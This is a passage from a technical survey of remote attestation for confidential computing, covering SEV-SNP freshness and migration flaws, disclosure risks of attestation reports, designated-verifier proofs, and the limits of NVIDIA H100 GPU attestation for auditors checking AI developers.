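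That rules out the first story but not the second, because the developer can save the March handle and use it in September. A verifier who receives reports every day avoids the problem by accepting only the current handle. A verifier who reads the report later needs proof that it already existed by some date. The developer could, for example, send the report's hash to a time-stamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time. If the authority stamped it at 09:00 on 3 March, the chip made the report between midnight and 09:00 that day, and anyone who trusts the distributor and the authority can verify both limits. In the draft, the handle distributor acts as a time-stamping authority, but its timestamps are included in new evidence rather than issued for evidence that already exists. Late verifiers would need both kinds of timestamp.

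Handles also take time to arrive, so a new handle and the one it replaces can be in use at the same time. Birkholz and colleagues recommend a fixed expiry time and a grace period that covers the longest expected delay. With daily handles and a ten-minute grace period, a verifier would accept the handle of 3 March until 00:10 on 4 March, and the report that came with it could be up to 24 hours and 10 minutes old. An auditor who needs to date reports more precisely has to ask for more frequent handles.

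Streaming, the last of the three models, replaces single requests with a subscription. The auditor subscribes on 1 March and supplies a handle, and the machine then keeps sending evidence. Later messages may contain only what has changed, but they must include changes that have since been reversed, so a setting altered on 12 April and restored on 13 April should still show up. This would suit an auditor who wants to know about a whole summer rather than just two days in it. SEV-SNP would tell him less than that, because MEASUREMENT covers what the hypervisor loaded at launch and stays the same however long the virtual machine runs. A daily series from 1 March to 10 September would be 194 reports with the same measurement. They would show that a virtual machine launched with program A was running each day, but they would not rule out a break-in in May.

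In the basic form of streaming, the evidence for each verifier has to contain that verifier's own handle, so only that verifier can be sure the evidence is fresh. A broker can distribute evidence to many verifiers, using handles from a common distributor, but then everyone has to trust both the broker and the distributor. The draft warns that a compromise of either "could undermine the entire remote attestation procedure".

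None of this is settled practice. The IETF working group began its last call for comments on *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (2025) in October 2025, according to the draft's history page, and one participant strongly objected to the draft going forward until specific issues had been dealt with. The April 2026 version was due to expire on 4 October 2026. The draft lists only one implementation, a prototype from the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, which covers challenge and response, the model that helps a late verifier least.

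### What a formal analysis proved

Paradžik, Derek and Horvat tested whether SEV-SNP's messages do what AMD intended. They used Tamarin, a program that takes a precise description of a protocol and either finds an attack or proves that the protocol as described has none. Their model has 43 rules covering launch, attestation, key derivation, swapping memory to disk, and live migration between computers. The attacker in the model controls the hypervisor and the cloud company, and can start any number of virtual machines, issue commands in any order, and steal certain keys.

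The model treats the cryptography as perfect and leaves out memory encryption, firmware updates and the VLEK. It also allows at most two migrations per virtual machine. A proof in Tamarin therefore shows that the sequence of messages is sound, but not that AMD's chips or firmware are free of bugs.

Paradžik and colleagues checked 42 security properties and proved 37 of them, including all the secrecy and freshness properties and every property they tested for virtual machines whose policy forbids migration. The five failures all involved virtual machines that the operator is allowed to move, and they had the same cause. The key that a virtual machine shares with the firmware moves with it, and the messages between them don't identify a particular computer, so a message sent on one computer is valid on another.

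In the failure that affects reports, a virtual machine on computer 1 requests a report. The hypervisor holds the request back, swaps the virtual machine out, and has it moved to computer 2. It then delivers the old request to computer 2's firmware, which accepts it and signs a report listing computer 2's chip identifier and firmware versions. The verifier wrongly concludes that the virtual machine was on computer 2 when it made the request. The other four failures are variations in which requests or replies for reports or derived keys cross between computers.

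By itself this is a small error, since the virtual machine had moved to computer 2 by the time the chip signed. Paradžik and colleagues also proved a weaker version of each failed property. For reports, the weaker version guarantees that a genuine virtual machine on some computer made the request.

They describe a more worrying attack that doesn't need the flaw in the messages. Suppose computer 1 has firmware with a known hole and computer 2 is fully patched. The operator runs the virtual machine on computer 1 and moves it to computer 2 only when it requests a report. Every report is accurate about computer 2, so a stranger who reads a year of them would think the virtual machine had always run on patched firmware. If the hole lets the operator read memory on computer 1, he can also copy the server's private key and defeat the check that ties a connection to the report. LAUNCH_TCB, another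 field that records the firmware version at launch, doesn't solve this, because the operator can launch the virtual machine on computer 2 and then move it to computer 1.

Nobody has demonstrated these attacks on real hardware, as far as the published work shows. The researchers didn't try, because no open-source hypervisor supported live migration for SEV-SNP at the time, and they don't claim that the attacks affect systems in use.

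### The proposed change

Paradžik and colleagues considered fixing this by issuing a new shared key after every move, so that old messages would stop working, but decided against recommending it. The firmware would have to change the virtual machine's memory each time it arrived on a new computer, and they couldn't see how to do that without a reboot. New keys also wouldn't stop an operator from moving the virtual machine back and forth.

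They propose relying instead on the migration agent, a separate protected virtual machine that carries out the moves. The agent is supposed to enforce rules about them, but AMD's specification doesn't define those rules. They want AMD to specify the policy that a compliant agent must enforce, and to warn readers that CHIP_ID and COMMITTED_TCB give weaker guarantees when the policy allows migration. When they required both computers in their model to have the same firmware version, the back-and-forth attack disappeared. A real agent could be more lenient and forbid only moves to older versions. They also suggest that a report could describe the set of computers on which the virtual machine may run. A third party would learn more from that than from the identity of a computer the virtual machine might leave a minute later.

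Paradžik and colleagues first announced something more ambitious than this. In the March 2024 version of the paper, they promised "slight modifications to the design" that would let third parties detect a move to a vulnerable computer. By the January 2025 version, they instead asked for a clearer specification and a stricter agent.

The researchers disclosed their findings to AMD, which doesn't appear to have replied publicly. They had analysed revision 1.55 of the specification, and AMD issued revision 1.57 in January 2025.

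A third-party verifier doesn't have to wait for AMD, because the report shows whether a virtual machine has a migration agent. If it has one, the verifier can request the agent's own report to find out what code the agent runs, but then has to appraise a second program. It is simpler to accept only reports whose policy forbids migration, since all the tested properties held in that case. The cloud company then has to shut down the virtual machine whenever it wants to service the host computer. Forbidding migration still leaves a gap in the proof, because the model doesn't cover guest-assisted migration, in which the virtual machine's own software helps with the move. To rule that out, the verifier has to look for it in the source code of the program being checked.

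## What does an undirected report disclose, and can it be confined to chosen verifiers?

The AI developer in the previous section sends a SEV-SNP report to everyone who connects to its server, so that users can check which program answers them. Competitors can also connect, see and verify the same fields, and collect as many reports as they like.

### What a rival or an attacker can infer

Reports now disclose more than they used to. *SoK* (2022), a survey of trusted execution environments, states that early reports contained only measurements and a nonce. SGX and SEV-SNP reports now also show whether the processor has simultaneous multithreading enabled, which lets two programs share one core. An attacker who can spy on programs through a shared core would check that flag first.

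| What the report shows | What a rival could infer | What an attacker could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | How many processors serve the public, and when the developer adds more | Which reports come from the one machine he can reach |
| Firmware versions | How quickly the developer or its cloud company installs updates | Which published flaws still work on this machine |
| Measurement | How often the developer changes its software, and how many versions it runs at once | Whether the machine runs a program with a known bug |
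| Hash of the approver's key | Which machines at different cloud companies run the same developer's software | Which machines to attack if he wants to hurt that developer |

A rival can estimate the size of the fleet without seeing all of it. Suppose it records 200 different chip identifiers on Monday and 200 on Tuesday, and 40 of Tuesday's chips were also in Monday's sample. If the developer assigns connections to machines at random, Monday's sample contained about 40/200, or a fifth, of the fleet, so the fleet has about

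200 × 200 / 40 = 1,000 processors.

Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate of the number of machines leaves out those that don't serve the public, such as those used for training, and the developer can distort it by sending all of a visitor's connections to the same few machines.

The measurement is a hash, so nobody can recover the program from it, but a rival can test guesses. If it suspects that the developer uses a certain release of public software, it can build a boot image with that release and compare the image's hash with the reported one. The hashes match only if every bit of the guess is right, including the start-up options. This works well against a developer who uses standard images, but hardly at all against one with a large private program.

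Certificates can also reveal roughly where a machine is. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a proposal for proving where a confidential virtual machine runs, the certificates for a cloud company's virtual security chip often include the machine's region and availability zone.

### Why the evidence outlasts the conversation

Anyone who obtains a signed attestation report can check that it is authentic. The same is true of many e-mails, because mail servers sign outgoing messages to help others filter spam. When WikiLeaks published the e-mails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, those signatures let strangers check that many of the e-mails were authentic.

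The messaging app Signal lets Bob be sure a message came from Alice, but he can't prove it to anyone else. Alice and Bob share the key that authenticates their messages, so Bob could have written the whole conversation himself. Similarly, an SEV workload owner can't convince an auditor that a report is genuine, because the owner shares the key that authenticates it and could have forged it. *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* (Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan, 2019) showed that Bob can use a TEE to prove to others that a message came from Alice.

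They ran Bob's side of Signal inside an SGX enclave, which attests to the transcript of the conversation. Alice has a long-term private key A and a temporary one a, and Bob has B and b. In its basic form, Signal derives the root key for the conversation as

KDF(g^ab || g^aB || g^Ab)

To compute each of the three values, a person needs one of the two private keys in its exponent. Bob can normally forge a conversation because he knows b and B. If the enclave generates b and never releases it, anyone outside the enclave needs both a and A to compute all three values, and only Alice has those. An outsider who trusts Intel but not Bob can therefore conclude that Alice's messages are genuine.

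Alice notices nothing, because the enclave sends her the same messages an ordinary phone would. Bob may not notice either, if somebody else has broken into his device. One student with no experience of SGX wrote the software in less than three months. To run it with full protection, an attacker in 2019 also needed a signing key approved by Intel, and Gunn and colleagues thought a well-resourced attacker could get one. Signal's developers replied that they didn't consider this an issue "that affects deniability in practice".

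The argument applies to any fact a program can check, not only to messages. A TEE can run the program and attest to the result, and everyone who trusts the TEE then has the same grounds for believing it. For example, a voter whose computer can determine how he voted could prove his vote to a vote-buyer.

By the same reasoning, directed attestation can produce transferable evidence. The owner of an SEV virtual machine can have an enclave on another computer handle her side of the launch, generating the TIK and keeping it secret. She then can't forge the launch measurement because she doesn't have the key, and the enclave can attest that a genuine AMD chip returned the measurement for program A. The auditor has to trust two TEEs instead of one, but no longer has to trust the owner. Gunn and colleagues suggest something similar for cars. An airbag sensor too weak to compute signatures could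 send a message with a MAC to a TEE in the vehicle, which would check the MAC and sign the message for accident investigators.

They also looked for ways to protect Alice. Bob's device could attest to her that his whole messaging program runs in a TEE and will never attest to what she writes, but she would have to trust a large program not to attest to it indirectly. The device could instead attest that Bob's key is outside the TEE, where he can use it to forge her messages. Alice would then need to trust only a very small program, but Bob would lose the TEE's protection for his key. Neither method works if Bob can add hardware, because he can run the original setup inside a second TEE. The remaining option is for the software not to identify Alice at all. She and Bob would compare keys in person, and his device would have no proof of her identity to pass on.

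### Encrypting the report and hiding the chip

These defences don't make a SEV-SNP report deniable, because the chip has signed it with a key that Bob never had. However, the developer can encrypt each report to the auditor instead of sending it to everyone. Rivals then can't read the contents, but ordinary users can no longer check the server. The auditor still sees every field and can pass the report on.

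Other methods hide which chip signed. A report signed with the VLEK, the key that AMD issues for a cloud company's whole fleet, hides the chip only if the CHIP_ID field is also blank. The Trusted Computing Group's first solution for security chips was a "privacy" certificate authority. The authority checks a chip's permanent key and certifies a fresh one, and verifiers see only the fresh key and its certificate. The authority can still link every fresh key to its chip, and could share that link with a verifier. It also has to be available whenever a chip needs a new certificate.

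Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), introduced in 2004, avoids this. It resembles a group signature, which lets any member of a group sign without revealing which member signed. An issuer, such as the chip's manufacturer, checks each chip once and gives it a credential for a secret number f that only the chip holds. The chip signs a report by proving in zero knowledge that it has a credential, so the verifier learns nothing else about the chip. In an ordinary group signature, a manager can later identify the signer, but in DAA nobody can, including the issuer.

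A chip and a verifier can also agree to make reports linkable. The chip then adds a pseudonym,

pseudonym = H(name)^f

where the name is a text they have agreed on, and proves that it used the same f as in its credential. If a regulator sets the name to "third quarter 2026", each chip has one pseudonym for that quarter. The regulator can count the chips without learning which ones they are or matching them to the next quarter's pseudonyms. With fully unlinkable reports, one chip could pass for a thousand. Pseudonyms also help after a break-in, because if someone extracts f from a chip and publishes it, verifiers can work out that chip's pseudonym and reject it.

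Researchers found security flaws in the original DAA scheme and in a later one. Intel's EPID, which SGX no longer uses, is a version of DAA. DAA hides only the chip's identity. The measurement and firmware versions remain readable, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the signature, so the recipient can pass the report to others who can verify it too.

### Convincing one verifier and nobody else

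To stop an auditor from convincing others with its evidence, a developer has to give him evidence that he could have made himself. With the method in *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996), the developer can prove to the auditor that "either the statement is true, or I know your secret key". The auditor knows that the developer doesn't have his key, so the statement must be true. If he shows the proof to someone else, that person can't tell whether he or the developer made it.

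Their worked example concerns a type of signature that the public can't check without help. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, and exponents are modulo q, the order of the generator g. Alice has the private key x and the public key X = g^x, and her signature on a message m is s = m^x. Bob has the private key y and the public key Y = g^y. To prove to Bob that s is correct, Alice picks random numbers w, r and t and computes

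c = g^w · Y^r, G = g^t, M = m^t

h = H(c, G, M)

d = t + x(h + w)

She sends Bob w, r, G, M and d. He recalculates c and h, then checks that

G · X^(h+w) = g^d and M · s^(h+w) = m^d

If s were wrong, Alice could pass this test only by adjusting w after seeing h. But h depends on c, and without Bob's private key she can't find a second pair (w, r) that gives the same c.

Bob can do this by picking random numbers d, u and v, and setting c = g^u, G = g^d · X^(−v) and M = m^d · s^(−v). He computes h from these, then sets w = v − h and r = (u − w)/y. Both equations now hold for any s, even a false one, and Cindy can't distinguish his forgery from a proof that Alice made.

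If an auditor takes Bob's place and a court takes Cindy's, the auditor is convinced that the developer ran program A because he knows he didn't make the proof himself. But the developer's lawyer can point out in court that the auditor could have made such a proof for any program in a fraction of a second. If the court believes the auditor anyway, it can take his word for what he saw and doesn't need the proof, as Jakobsson and colleagues say of Cindy.

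Gunn and colleagues point out that a judge can hear Bob under oath or have a trusted technician examine his device. A regulator with designated evidence could therefore still win a case through its inspector's testimony, but a second regulator in a country that distrusts the first would have no reason to accept that testimony.

The developer can designate both regulators from the start by using the product of their public keys in place of a single verifier's key. Each regulator is convinced as long as it has kept its own private key secret. Outsiders aren't convinced, because the regulators could have forged the proof together. A regulator that joins later needs a new proof.

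The scheme is weaker when the auditor is known to be honest, because a proof stolen from his files will convince people who believe he would never forge one. Jakobsson and colleagues therefore describe a stronger version that encrypts the proof to him, so that a thief can't tell it from random data. In *Efficient Designated Verifier Signatures*, Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch (2003) built a signature that nobody else can check without the chosen verifier's help.

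The auditor could also give up his ability to forge proofs. If he and the second regulator generate his key together and each keep part of it, he can't forge alone, and a proof designated to him convinces them both. To prevent this, Jakobsson and colleagues propose that the authority certifying his key make him prove, while he can't communicate with anyone else, that he knows all of it. The auditor could instead generate his key inside a TEE that checks proofs but never forges them, and have it attest to every proof it accepts. The developer could then demand evidence that the auditor's key is outside any TEE, as in the second defence for Alice, but this has the same weakness if the auditor can add hardware.

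None of the AMD or Intel systems described so far makes designated-verifier signatures, but the holder of an ordinary signature can sometimes convert it into one. *Universal Designated-Verifier Signatures* (Steinfeld, Bull and colleagues) defined this conversion, and *Efficient Extension of Standard Schnorr/RSA signatures into Universal Designated-Verifier Signatures* (Steinfeld, Wang and Pieprzyk, 2003) extended it to standard Schnorr and RSA signatures. SEV-SNP, however, uses ECDSA. Even with a suitable conversion, the original report would remain in the developer's files and could leak from there.

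### Proving something about a report

The conversion changes only the signature, so the auditor still reads every field. *Universal Designated Verifier Signature Proof* (Baek, Safavi-Naini and Susilo) addresses the related problem of proving that one holds a valid signature without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof could also keep the report private. The developer would prove that it holds a report with a valid AMD signature, a measurement on an approved list, recent enough firmware and a policy that forbids debugging.

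*Proof of Cloud* proposes something like this to hide the region and zone. The virtual machine would prove that the evidence from its TEE agrees with the evidence from the cloud company's virtual security chip, and that the chip's evidence has a certificate from an approved cloud company. The approved certificates would form a Merkle tree, which hashes a list in pairs until one hash is left. With a million entries, about 20 hashes can show that an entry is on the list. The main obstacle is that cloud companies would have to publish the information that goes into the tree.

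A zero-knowledge proof that a machine's measurement is on an approved list reveals less when the list is long. If the list has only one measurement, the verifier learns exactly what the machine is running. Zero knowledge alone also doesn't confine a proof to one verifier. Anyone can check a publicly verifiable proof and pass it on, like a signature. The developer could instead make the proof convincing only to a chosen verifier, using a general method that Jakobsson and colleagues give for a common type of zero-knowledge proof.

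*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) uses TEEs rather than mathematics to hide a program's source code. One TEE builds the program and attests that source code with digest S produces measurement M. Another runs automated checks on the same source and attests that S received a certain verdict. An auditor who then finds M in a live report knows that the running program passed the checks, without seeing the code. Imamura regards this as a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof, and built a prototype on SGX that runs Bandit, a security analyser, on Python code. M is still visible, so a rival can tell when the software changes. The verdict's usefulness also depends on the tool that produced it. An auditor couldn't learn from a search for security holes whether program A records dangerous requests.

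A verifier who already knows what measurement to expect needs only a yes or no. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, designed for the Red Cross, which wants a digital emblem that marks hospital computers as off limits in wartime. The verifier supplies a guess and learns nothing about the measurement except whether the guess is right. Producing the evidence takes about 144 milliseconds per connection. A rival could also use a test like this to check guesses about an AI developer's software, but it would need a new connection for each guess. With an ordinary report, it can check millions of guesses on its own computers.

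### Who decides what to disclose?

*Attestation: Evidence and Trust* (Coker, Guttman and colleagues, 2008) argues that the machine being checked, or its owner, should decide which measurements go to which verifier, and that the machine should be able to enforce that policy. The paper calls this principle constrained disclosure. Measurements can compromise a user's privacy or reveal an unfixed flaw to an attacker. The verifier therefore has to identify itself, and the machine may demand an attestation from the verifier before giving its own. Coker and colleagues expect owners to be more willing to take part on these terms.

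An AI developer could make the same argument, since it has little reason to publish its firmware versions just so that one auditor can read them.

But an owner who controls disclosure can also withhold unfavourable reports. Suppose the developer runs program A on 900 machines and program B on 100, and sends the auditor only the 900 reports for A. Every report the auditor receives is genuine, and none of the methods above would reveal the other 100. A zero-knowledge proof that the developer holds a good report doesn't show that there are no bad ones, which is what the auditor wants to know.

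To detect machines running B, the auditor has to know how many machines should report and count a missing report as a failure. Suppose the developer has declared 1,000 machines and 100 of them run B. If the auditor picks 30 at random and sends each a nonce, the chance that he misses all 100 is about 0.9^30, or 4%. He has to set a short deadline, or the developer could relaunch the chosen machines with A before they report. He also has to be able to tell the machines apart, or the developer could answer for one machine with a report from another. Chip identifiers or DAA pseudonyms that the developer registers in advance would let him do this. The developer could then still control which fields the auditor sees, but not which machines report.

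Coker and colleagues recognise that constrained disclosure conflicts with another of their principles, that verifiers should be able to get comprehensive information. They propose a go-between that both sides partly trust. It would receive the full reports from all 1,000 machines and tell the auditor only that 100 of them were running an unapproved program. The auditor would have to trust the go-between to report honestly, and the developer would have to trust it to keep everything else secret. Like the auditor, the go-between could notice a missing report only if it knew about the machine, so a developer could still run program B on undeclared machines.

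## What can an outsider verify about an AI accelerator?

In the examples above, program A runs on a general-purpose processor (CPU), whose report doesn't cover the other chips in the machine. AI models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, chips built to do many multiplications at once, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA gave its data-centre GPUs a confidential mode and their own signed report with the Hopper generation, best known for the H100.

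A GPU can use this mode only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, under AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). NVIDIA has published little about how the mode works inside the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the exchanges between NVIDIA's software and an H100.

### The device key and the protected session

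During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into the fuses of each GPU. According to its white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. An outsider has to take NVIDIA's word for the destruction, since examining the chip can't show whether a copy exists elsewhere.

The GPU signs reports with an attestation key, which it derives at reset from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and three more certificates lead from the identity key to NVIDIA's root. The driver supplies the root certificate along with two others, so a malicious driver could supply a false root and a forged chain beneath it. NVIDIA's verifier therefore replaces the root with its own copy, then checks with an NVIDIA service whether the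 company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

When the driver starts inside the virtual machine, it establishes a master secret with the GPU by Diffie-Hellman exchange, using the industry protocol SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). On an H100, the driver and GPU derive 44 session keys from this secret, most of them for the engines that copy data. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the driver encrypts data and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU then copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it.

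The H100 then works on unencrypted data in unencrypted memory. NVIDIA considers that memory safe from common physical tools because it sits in the same package as the chip. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters, describes the mode as extending memory encryption to the GPU's memory, but according to NVIDIA this is wrong for the H100.

A firewall keeps the operator out of the protected memory and most of the control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read every register address that the host can reach. About 8% returned a value with confidential mode off, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, with it on. They couldn't find out what every one of those fields does, and want NVIDIA to explain why the fields remain readable.

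NVIDIA's threat model covers an operator who controls the host's software, intercepts traffic between CPU and GPU, installs old firmware or replays messages. It excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks. The model protects the workload owner, but in an audit the workload owner may be the AI developer under examination.

### Checking the report

The checking party supplies a nonce of at least 128 bits, and the GPU returns a report signed with its attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also contains a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses those versions to download the matching reference values, which NVIDIA publishes in signed files.

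NVIDIA runs its own verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. It checks the certificates, the signature and the measurements, and returns a signed token with its findings, as in the passport model. The service also stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects it if it is reused for the same GPU. According to Nertney, only the server instance that first saw the nonce does this, so a careful auditor would compare the nonce himself.

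The alternative is a local verifier, which can run inside the virtual machine or elsewhere. This only partly removes the dependence on NVIDIA. Intel notes that the local verifier in its Trust Authority replaces only the call to the attestation service and still gets all its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Nertney mentions checking without a network connection, which risks missing a recent revocation.

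NVIDIA recommends its own attestation service in the title of one documentation page, *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. That may be good advice for a customer who would otherwise configure a verifier badly, but an auditor who wants to rely on as few verdicts as possible has reason to prefer a local verifier. Using the service also adds to what a report discloses. Under the terms for the research version, which forbid production use, NVIDIA collects the customer's IP address and information identifying the GPU.

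Whichever verifier the auditor uses, he can't read the source code behind most of the reference values, because NVIDIA keeps the GPU's firmware closed. A match shows that the GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA released, which may have flaws. Gu and colleagues found that the channel carrying commands to the H100 encrypts them but leaves most of the surrounding metadata readable. An operator could use this metadata to follow the progress of commands, and perhaps to repeat, reorder or drop some. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA. Their GPU was running signed firmware in confidential mode, so attestation alone would not have warned its user.

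### Who can request a report, and who can verify it?

GPU attestation is undirected, so anyone who has a report and NVIDIA's certificates can verify it.

Obtaining a report is harder. The published designs mostly support the claim, sometimes made, that in confidential mode only the workload owner's virtual machine can do it. Gu and colleagues describe a verifier inside the virtual machine that gets the report through the driver. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, by Yeluri, Yoon and other Intel and NVIDIA engineers, also describes sending the request to the driver inside the virtual machine. The operator has a separate management controller for servicing the machine remotely, but Nertney writes that in confidential mode the H100 gives that controller only anonymous information about the card's health.

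The claim is still too broad in two respects. First, Nertney advises the operator to attest all its hardware before it creates any virtual machines, so an operator may hold reports from before the workload owner arrived. Second, the claim may not hold if the way GPUs connect to CPUs changes. Under Trusted I/O, a set of standards that would let a GPU access a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, the host starts the attestation. A trusted component on the CPU's side then checks the device and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision. Linux gained initial support for Trusted I/O in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver at that time still used shared buffers for both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell.

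For now, an auditor who wants a current report from a GPU in use needs the cooperation of whoever controls the virtual machine. If the developer controls it and refuses, the auditor can't get the report through the cloud company instead. That may be possible with SEV-SNP, where the hypervisor can request a report.

### What the report leaves out

*EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a design for confidential AI, states that a valid attestation report shows "an NVIDIA-manufactured Hopper GPU running in CC-enabled mode", where CC stands for confidential computing. An auditor usually wants to know more than that.

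| The auditor's question | GPU report | CPU report |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA GPU? | Yes | No |
| Which firmware does the GPU run, and is confidential mode on? | Yes | No |
| Is the GPU's driver unaltered? | No, it only identifies the version | Only if the measurements cover the driver |
| Which program controls the GPU? | No | Yes, as far as the measurements go |
| Which model and data did the program load? | No | Only if the measured program checks and records them |
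| How much computation did the GPU do? | No | Only if the measured program counts it |
| Where is the machine? | No | No |

The model is missing from the attestation report because its weights, the numbers that training produces, reach the GPU as ordinary data. The GPU measures its own firmware, but it handles weights the same way it handles user questions. It also doesn't keep a signed count of its operations. Confidential mode makes counting harder, because NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in that mode to stop an attacker from inferring what the GPU is doing.

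Only the CPU's report can identify the workload, so *C8s* treats the CPU as the "trust anchor". Suppose program A contains the driver and a GPU verifier, and its source code allows a model to load only after the GPU passes. The auditor reads the code, calculates its measurement and finds that measurement in the CPU's report. He can then conclude, without seeing the GPU's report, that the GPU passed. This conclusion holds only if A is the program he read and the measurement covers all the code that communicates with the GPU.

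### Two genuine reports from two machines

Suppose A leaves the GPU check to the auditor. The developer runs A in a confidential virtual machine on computer 1, whose GPU has confidential mode switched off. Computer 2 has an H100 with the mode on. The auditor asks for a CPU report and a GPU report and sends a nonce for each. The developer gets the CPU report from computer 1, forwards the other nonce to computer 2 to get the GPU report, and sends both reports to the auditor.

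Both signatures are valid and both nonces match. The auditor concludes that A's model runs on a protected GPU, but the operator of computer 1 can read the weights and every user's questions in the GPU's memory. Sending one nonce to both chips doesn't help, because the developer can forward that nonce too.

A can close the gap by requesting the GPU's report itself, over its own session with the GPU, and then asking the CPU for a report with

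REPORT_DATA = SHA-512(pk || auditor's nonce || GPU report)

where pk is A's public key, as before. The CPU's signature now covers the GPU's report, and the auditor knows that A vouched for the pair. He still relies on A's driver to have asked the GPU that A actually uses.

Existing products combine CPU and GPU evidence in different ways. *C8s* puts the GPU's evidence into one report for the whole machine, and a verifier checks it alongside the CPU's measurement. Intel's Trust Authority can issue a composite token with separate findings for the CPU and the GPU, and NVIDIA's service checks the GPU. Intel's signature on the token shows that one client submitted both pieces of evidence. To conclude that both came from one machine, the relying party also needs the CPU's measurement to establish that the client was honest.

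There is no settled way to attest a system that combines devices from different vendors. In *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a talk at the 2026 FOSDEM conference, Deshpande described a CPU with a GPU as a "composite attester" that may need a separate verifier from each vendor. He pointed to two IETF drafts, one on composite attesters and one on coordinating their verifiers.

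### A test on Google Cloud

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS describes trying to join the two kinds of evidence on Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and H100s. Google offered these machines only in a private preview at the time.

Intel's composite method didn't work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS chained the two attestations by hand:

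1. The client sends a nonce to a server program inside the confidential virtual machine.
2. The server generates a key pair and a certificate, and returns a TDX report whose data field covers the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks Intel's signature, the measurements, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection to the server and confirms that the server uses the same certificate.
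5. The server draws a second nonce, attests the GPU, and returns the token from NVIDIA's service.
6. The client checks the token against its policy, then uploads its workload over the same connection.

The client could verify both chips, and the certificate tied the client's connection to the attested virtual machine. CENSUS also reproduced several reference values itself. It calculated one start-up measurement in advance, and its result matched the actual value exactly. It also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the same hash as Intel's signed version.

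Step 5 has a weakness that CENSUS doesn't list among its findings. The client never chooses the GPU's nonce, so it relies on the server to generate a fresh one and to query the GPU in the server's own machine. A dishonest server could return another machine's token over the authenticated connection. The measurements in step 3 prevent this only if they cover the server's code.

CENSUS identifies the driver as a gap, because the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could tamper with the session keys while the GPU kept producing valid reports. The owner therefore has to protect the driver on the CPU side, for example with a Linux feature that checks every block of the disk against a measured hash. In CENSUS's set-up, a script installed the drivers when the machine first booted, so measurements of the firmware and kernel alone wouldn't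 have identified them.

Other gaps concern code that outsiders can't inspect. Google supplies a tool for checking the virtual machine's firmware measurement, but not the firmware's source code. Intel's report includes a measurement of the TDX module, the software that isolates the virtual machines, but CENSUS found no official way to rebuild the module and reproduce the measurement. The field that should identify the module's signer was empty, which Intel said is normal when Intel is the signer.

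CENSUS also argues that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, and so could sign a false report that passes every check. It considers this unlikely, but for an auditor in a country that distrusts the US government, this matters more than any of the other findings. NVIDIA says it destroys its copies of the GPUs' private keys, which would be reassuring, but an outsider can't confirm it.

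The study is from April 2025 and covers one cloud company's early-access machines, so some of these problems may no longer exist. The composite method failed because of a compatibility fault that Intel and Google could fix. The driver gap results from what the GPU measures, so a verifier should assume it exists until NVIDIA changes those measurements.

### Many accelerators at once

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. In 2023 Nertney described encrypting this data on the H100, but NVIDIA's first software releases allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. The later "Protected PCIe" mode (PCIe connects the CPU to the GPU) allows several GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. An operator who taps NVLink on such a machine could read or alter the data passing between the GPUs, even though each one attests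 correctly.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a comparison of CPU and GPU protection, says they also encrypt their own memory, but it does not test this because no Blackwell machines in confidential mode were available for the study.

The more chips a machine has, the more evidence an auditor has to check. Gu and colleagues used a machine with eight H100s and four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's *Advanced Documentation* lists separate claims for GPUs and NVSwitches, so an auditor would have to check twelve sets of claims as well as the CPU's report. A thousand such machines would produce 13,000 pieces of evidence.

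In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) calls the existing tools a patchwork. He proposes extending them to whole data centres and combining them with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls, so that a third party could check the building as well as the chips. He says this needs research and, above all, precise standards, because regulators can't require something that nobody has specified.

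An auditor also can't assume that NVIDIA's scheme applies to accelerators from AMD, Google or Amazon. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's as the only accelerator TEE becoming widely available. Trusted I/O could give different makers' devices a common way to join a confidential virtual machine, but each maker would still need its own device keys, certificates and reference values.

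Many rented GPUs offer the customer no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes software that checks these GPUs using timing. It measures tiny delays inside the GPU, which differ between models and even between individual chips of one model, and response times from public servers, which give a rough location. In the paper's test, it told Blackwell chips apart with 100% accuracy. But no key in the chip signs the result, so an outsider has to trust whoever ran the software. This makes the method more useful to a customer who distrusts her cloud company than to an auditor who distrusts the customer.

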